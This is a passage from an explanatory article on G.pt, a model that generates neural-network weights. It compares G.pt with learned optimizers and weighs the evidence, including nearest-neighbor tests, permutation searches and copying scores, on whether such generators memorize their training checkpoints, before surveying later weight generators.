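| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion parameters | Better than tuned AdamW on language models and ImageNet, about equal on Atari games |
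| ELO with Celo2 | 6.4 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion parameters | Better than tuned AdamW on all five language and image tasks |

ELO's results are strong against AdamW, still a standard optimizer. A vision transformer trained with ELO reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, compared with 74.0% with AdamW. The gap was smaller for a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, which reached 76.1% with ELO and 75.8% with AdamW. Huang and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and image augmentation for each method, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

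Muon is harder to beat. On a language model of 124 million parameters, the better version of Celo2 finished with a loss of 3.3559 and Muon with 3.3564, effectively a tie. ELO beat Muon at that size and at a smaller one, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion parameters. Celo2 needs more memory than Adam and takes about 1.3 times as long to run.

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) reduced the compute needed for training further, to 0.87 GPU-hours, in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*. Their optimizer stores averages of past gradients and learns how to weight them in each update. They trained it on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each, about the size of G.pt's targets, and it then worked on small language, vision and graph models. It mostly beat Adam, but they ran Adam with its default settings, so this is weaker evidence than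 the results for Celo2 and ELO.

By the estimate above, training the MNIST version of G.pt takes the same order of magnitude of computation as training these 2026 optimizers, but Celo2 can do two things that G.pt cannot. After learning from toy classifiers, Celo2 could train a language model a million times larger, because the gradients supply the details of each new problem. It can also keep improving a network past the best result in its own training data.

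G.pt can aim for a chosen loss, error or return, sample several networks for the same request, and make a large change to a network's weights without calculating a gradient. It can also start from a partly trained network, since its training pairs include checkpoints from every stage of a run. By contrast, when Metz and colleagues used VeLO to continue training a network that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss immediately spiked.

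## Whether G.pt generalizes or copies its training checkpoints

### Scaling the model and the data

G.pt might produce good networks because it has learned how training changes a network's weights, or because it has stored the results of old training runs and returns them. Peebles and colleagues first looked at how well G.pt follows prompts on unseen starting weights as the model and its training data grow.

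Peebles et al. trained six versions of G.pt, with transformer vectors from 64 to 2,048 numbers long and between about 2 million and 858 million parameters. Each version's score was the best prompt alignment it reached at any point in training, which slightly overstates how well they all did. The larger versions did much better, and performance had not levelled off by the largest size.

The researchers then trained the largest version of G.pt on 500, 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 55,000 runs, each with 200 checkpoints. The runs presumably came from CIFAR-10, the only task with that many. Prompt alignment leveled off after 25,000 runs (5 million checkpoints), and the researchers suggest that G.pt may need to be even larger to benefit from more data.

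These curves don't rule out copying. A lookup table that ignored the starting weights and returned a stored checkpoint whose loss matched the prompt would have nearly perfect prompt alignment for any starting network. It would also do about as well as G.pt at training a network in one step, or better, because G.pt rarely outperforms the best checkpoints in its data. Larger models can also store more checkpoints, so their higher scores are consistent with either copying or generalization. One has to compare the weights themselves to find out whether the nearest-neighbor quip that Peebles attributes to Efros applies to G.pt.

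G.pt's sensitivity to its starting weights is evidence, as Peebles and colleagues argue, that G.pt hasn't memorized a single network for each loss. But it could still have memorized many networks and be using the starting weights to choose among them.

### The nearest-neighbor test

Peebles and colleagues tested for copying with training runs they had kept out of G.pt's training data. For each of these test runs, they gave G.pt the random starting weights and a prompt, and sampled one network. They then looked for the saved checkpoint whose weights were closest to the sampled network's in Euclidean distance, searching both the 200 checkpoints from the same test run and the millions in G.pt's training data.

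The nearest-neighbor score is the percentage of test runs for which the weights G.pt generates are closer to a checkpoint from that run than to any checkpoint in its training data. In these cases, G.pt has come closer to predicting what SGD or Adam did from the same starting weights than to copying a training checkpoint.

The Cartpole model and both CIFAR-10 models scored 100% at every prompt. The two MNIST models also scored 100% at most prompts, but their scores fell to about 15–20% when prompted for the lowest losses and errors. Peebles and colleagues suggest this may be because the MNIST models were trained on only about a fifth as many runs as the others.

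A score of 15–20% is far above chance. The nearest neighbor can come from the one test run or any of 10,228 training runs, so if the starting weights had no influence on the output, it would come from the test run about 0.01% of the time. A low score could also occur without copying, because a good network unlike any saved checkpoint would probably have its nearest neighbor in the training data, which contain many more networks.

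The scores of 100% are weaker evidence of generalization than they seem. An untrained G.pt would also score 100%, because it returns the starting weights unchanged, and those weights are among the 200 checkpoints from each test run. The test is therefore informative only when the generated network also achieves the prompted loss. Even then, the generated network could be close to the test run largely because G.pt barely changed many of the starting weights.

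This may also help explain why the MNIST scores depend on the prompt. A high-loss prompt corresponds to a network from early in training, when the weights have moved little. By the end of a run they have moved much further. Even the weights attached to always-black pixels, which receive no gradient from the images, shrink throughout training because the researchers used weight decay. The starting weights are thus less useful at low losses, where G.pt has to predict more of the result. A useful control would be to add the change in weights from an unrelated training run to the test run's starting weights and see how often the result passed the test.

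G.pt could also reproduce a training network with its hidden units in a different order, because it trains on randomly reordered copies of its checkpoints. The Euclidean distance between such a copy and the original could be large. Peebles and colleagues describe only plain Euclidean distances and don't mention searching over orderings. If they did not search, the test could have counted some reordered copies as new networks.

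### Evidence of copying on MNIST

Zeng and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, released in 2025 and published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. They concluded that all four weight generators they examined work largely by memorization, producing replicas or simple interpolations of their training checkpoints. To test G.pt, they prompted the released MNIST loss model for zero loss.

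They compared each generated network with the final checkpoints of the 10,228 training runs. Unlike Peebles and colleagues, they accounted for reordering by searching over permutations of the hidden units. They also measured how far each training network was from the nearest other training network, which shows how close two independently trained networks normally come. The CVPR supplement gives the average distances for G.pt and two of the other generators:

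| Generator | Training network to nearest other training network | Generated network to nearest training network | Second distance as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.pt (MNIST) | 3.64 | 2.25 | 62% |
| Hyper-Representations | 49.97 | 8.11 | 16% |
| *HyperDiffusion* | 109.5 | 7.03 | 6% |

G.pt's networks are almost as accurate as independently trained networks (94.0% compared with 94.4%), but they are closer to the training networks than independently trained networks are to each other. G.pt still copies much less closely than the other two generators. *HyperDiffusion*'s outputs are near duplicates of its training networks, while G.pt's are typically more than half as far from the nearest training network as a newly trained network would be.

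Some of G.pt's shorter distance could arise without copying. Many weights in an MNIST classifier hardly matter and keep some randomness from initialization. A generator might instead give those weights their average values. If two networks differ only by independent random variation around the same average, that average is about 29% closer to each network than the networks are to each other. G.pt's gap is 38%, so this averaging might account for a good part of it, though nobody has measured how much G.pt does this.

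The similarity is also visible when the weights are plotted. Zeng and colleagues ranked G.pt's networks by distance from the training data and plotted examples from across the ranking. Each closely resembled its nearest training network except the most distant, which differed moderately.

Peebles et al. then generated 50,000 networks with G.pt and matched each to its nearest training network. About 48% of the training networks were never the nearest match. If every training network had been equally likely to match, fewer than 1% would have gone unmatched. G.pt's outputs therefore cluster around some training networks much more than others.

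### Whether the generated networks behave differently

Two networks can have different weights and still make the same predictions, so Zeng and colleagues also compared predictions. G.pt's classifiers agreed with their nearest training networks on 98.2% of test images, compared with 97.9% for training networks and their own nearest neighbors. This 0.3-point difference is much weaker evidence of copying than the result for Hyper-Representations, where agreement was 98.5% for generated networks and 75.6% for training networks.

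Accurate classifiers have to agree on most images anyway. If two classifiers are each right 94.5% of the time, they must agree on at least 89% of the images. Zeng and colleagues therefore used a stricter measure that considers only mistakes:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_1 \cup I_2|}$$

I₁ and I₂ are the sets of test images that the two networks get wrong. If each network makes 500 mistakes and they share 400, the similarity is 400/600, or 0.67. The score ranges from 0, when the networks have no mistakes in common, to 1, when they make the same mistakes.

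Using this measure, they compared G.pt with picking a training checkpoint at random and adding a little noise to every weight. More noise makes the network's mistakes more distinctive but lowers its accuracy. G.pt did not achieve a better combination of accuracy and novelty. So for making a varied collection of good MNIST classifiers, the 378-million-parameter generator has no advantage over adding noise to existing ones. However, G.pt's original purpose was to reach a requested loss from given starting weights, which adding noise can't do.

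Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce the copying by changing how they trained G.pt:

| Version | G.pt parameters | Accuracy of generated networks | Distance to nearest training network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 378 million | 94.0% | 2.25 |
| One-third of the training | 378 million | 94.0% | 2.40 |
| Wider | 579 million | 93.6% | 2.12 |
| More layers | 605 million | 93.9% | 2.08 |
| Narrower | 220 million | 93.6% | 2.51 |
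| Fewer layers | 208 million | 86.6% | 3.70 |
| 20% dropout | 378 million | 92.5% | 3.13 |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which usually discourages memorization. It moved the generated networks most of the way to the normal distance of 3.64 but lowered their accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Removing layers moved them further and ruined many of them. The two larger versions stayed closer to the training data than the original did and were no more accurate. In the scaling study, larger models followed prompts better, but on MNIST, with this amount of data, the extra size seems to have led to closer copying.

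### How the two tests fit together

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zeng and colleagues tested MNIST at a prompt of zero loss, where Peebles and colleagues had found their lowest scores. In the original test, too, most networks generated in that region were closer to a training checkpoint than to the run they started from. This region matters most in practice because users normally want a low loss.

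The tests also measure different things, so a network can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a generated network is at a distance of 2.0 from a checkpoint in its own test run and 2.25 from the nearest training network. It passes the original test because the test run is closer. It would still look like a partial copy to Zeng and colleagues, because 2.25 is less than the 3.64 that normally separates independently trained networks.

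Zeng and colleagues did not test the Cartpole or CIFAR-10 models, so the evidence that those models generalize is still the original score of 100%. That score is encouraging, particularly since it holds at low losses, but it is hard to interpret because the starting weights help the models and some outputs may be reordered copies of training checkpoints. A permutation search on CIFAR-10 would be a good way to check for such copies.

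### More data and less copying

In the most important new experiment in the CVPR supplement, Zeng and colleagues increased G.pt's MNIST dataset from 2.1 million checkpoints to 20.4 million, which would be about 102,000 runs at 200 checkpoints each. They measured the effect with a copying score that Meehan and colleagues proposed for generative models in general.

The score compares generated networks with held-out networks, which come from ordinary training but were not in the generator's data. One puts the m generated and n held-out networks into a single list, ordered by distance to the nearest training network, and gives rank 1 to the closest. R is the sum of the generated networks' ranks. Then:

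$$U = R - \frac{m(m+1)}{2}, \qquad Z_U = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

U is the number of pairs of one generated and one held-out network in which the generated network is farther from the training data. If the generator had learned the true distribution, this would happen in about half of the mn pairs, and Z_U would be near zero. A strongly negative Z_U means the generated networks are suspiciously close to the training data, while a strongly positive one means they are unusually far away, which can be a sign of poor quality. Z_U also depends on how many networks are compared, so it shows how clearly the two groups differ more than how large the difference is.

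| G.pt training checkpoints | Training network to nearest other training network | Generated network to nearest training network | Copying score Z_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 million | 3.64 | 2.25 | −8.5 |
| 20.4 million | 2.70 | 2.78 | 3.5 |

With ten times as many checkpoints, the training networks were closer together, but G.pt's outputs were further from the training data than before. They were about as far from it as training networks normally are from each other, and the copying score became positive. If G.pt had kept copying, its outputs should have stayed at least as close to the training data as before.

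This supports the guess by Peebles and colleagues that the MNIST models had too few training runs. It also suggests that memorization, though present in the released MNIST model, is not an inevitable result of G.pt's method. The CIFAR-10 and Cartpole models learned from roughly 55,000 and 48,000 runs, which is between the sizes of the two MNIST datasets. They may well copy less than the released MNIST model, though this is an inference from one task to two others.

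The result also affects how to interpret the plateau in the scaling study. Prompt alignment doesn't measure copying, so more data might keep making the generated networks more original even after alignment stops improving.

More training data doesn't stop every weight generator from copying. When Zeng and colleagues increased the training set of Hyper-Representations from 2,896 checkpoints to 24,136, its copying score stayed at −13.6. *HyperDiffusion* had the lowest possible score, −30.8, and its score didn't change when they replaced its training networks with random, untrained weights. It reproduced those just as closely, so it evidently has enough capacity to memorize data with no pattern to learn.

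Image generators seem to need fewer examples than weight generators. Zeng and colleagues found that a standard diffusion model often replicated its training images when trained on 100 or 500 photographs of flowers, but produced new flowers when trained on 2,749, the same number of examples that *HyperDiffusion* had. This shows that a dataset large enough for images can be far too small for weights. It doesn't prove that weights are harder to learn, because the two models also differ in size and design.

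### Weight generators after G.pt

Later researchers mostly dropped G.pt's starting weights and loss prompts and tried to generate larger or more useful networks. One well-known example is p-diff, which Kai Wang and colleagues described in *Neural Network Diffusion* (2024). Its main experiment used a ResNet-18, a much larger image classifier than any of G.pt's, but p-diff generated only the last two normalization layers, which contain about 2,000 numbers, fewer than G.pt generates for MNIST.

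P-diff, the fourth generator that Zeng and colleagues examined, was trained on 300 checkpoints from consecutive steps of a single training run. The average distance between two of these checkpoints was 6.9, compared with 46.1 between networks trained from scratch. P-diff's outputs were farther from the training checkpoints than those checkpoints were from each other, and they beat the noise baseline. But Zeng and colleagues found that the generated values clustered around the training average, so p-diff seems to interpolate within a very small region.

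*Recurrent Diffusion for Large-Scale Parameter Generation* (2025), known as RPG, made it practical to generate larger networks, including ones with hundreds of millions of parameters on a single GPU. It divides a network's parameters into pieces, uses a recurrent model to capture how the pieces relate, and generates the pieces by diffusion.

*DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) handles the ordering of hidden units by rearranging them in the training networks beforehand so that similar units line up, a process called re-basining. G.pt relies on augmented examples instead. *DeepWeightFlow* generates weights with flow matching, a method related to diffusion that learns to move a point steadily from random noise to a realistic sample. In an April 2026 summary, Gupta and Biggs report that it generates complete weights for MLPs, ResNets, vision transformers and the language model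 BERT, and that these networks perform well without further training.

Starting every network from the same pretrained model also avoids the ordering problem. Efros returned to weight generation with this approach in 2024, working with Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues. They trained 60,000 copies of one image generator, each to depict a different person. Because the copies share a starting point, a given weight plays a similar role in all of them, and the researchers could describe the whole collection with a linear subspace. Sampling a point from that subspace gives an image generator for a new, invented face, and moving in a particular direction changes a feature of the face.

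Generators of language-model adapters have the same advantage. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a large model to specialize it for a task, while the model's original weights stay fixed. The generator produces far fewer numbers, all for one known model. *Position: Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality*, a 2026 paper that argues for much wider use of weight generation, reports that generated weights often match fine-tuning while reducing the resources needed for adaptation by orders of magnitude.

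As of 2026, weight generation works best for adapters and other modifications of a shared base model, and for complete networks of moderate size when many trained examples exist. Generating a complete large language model is much further off. On MNIST, G.pt still copied when it was trained on checkpoints from more than 10,000 runs and stopped only with roughly ten times as many, and nobody can afford to train even 10,000 large language models from scratch. Accurate generated networks can still be copies, so each new method needs its own test for copying, with a search over reordered units and a comparison with simple noise.
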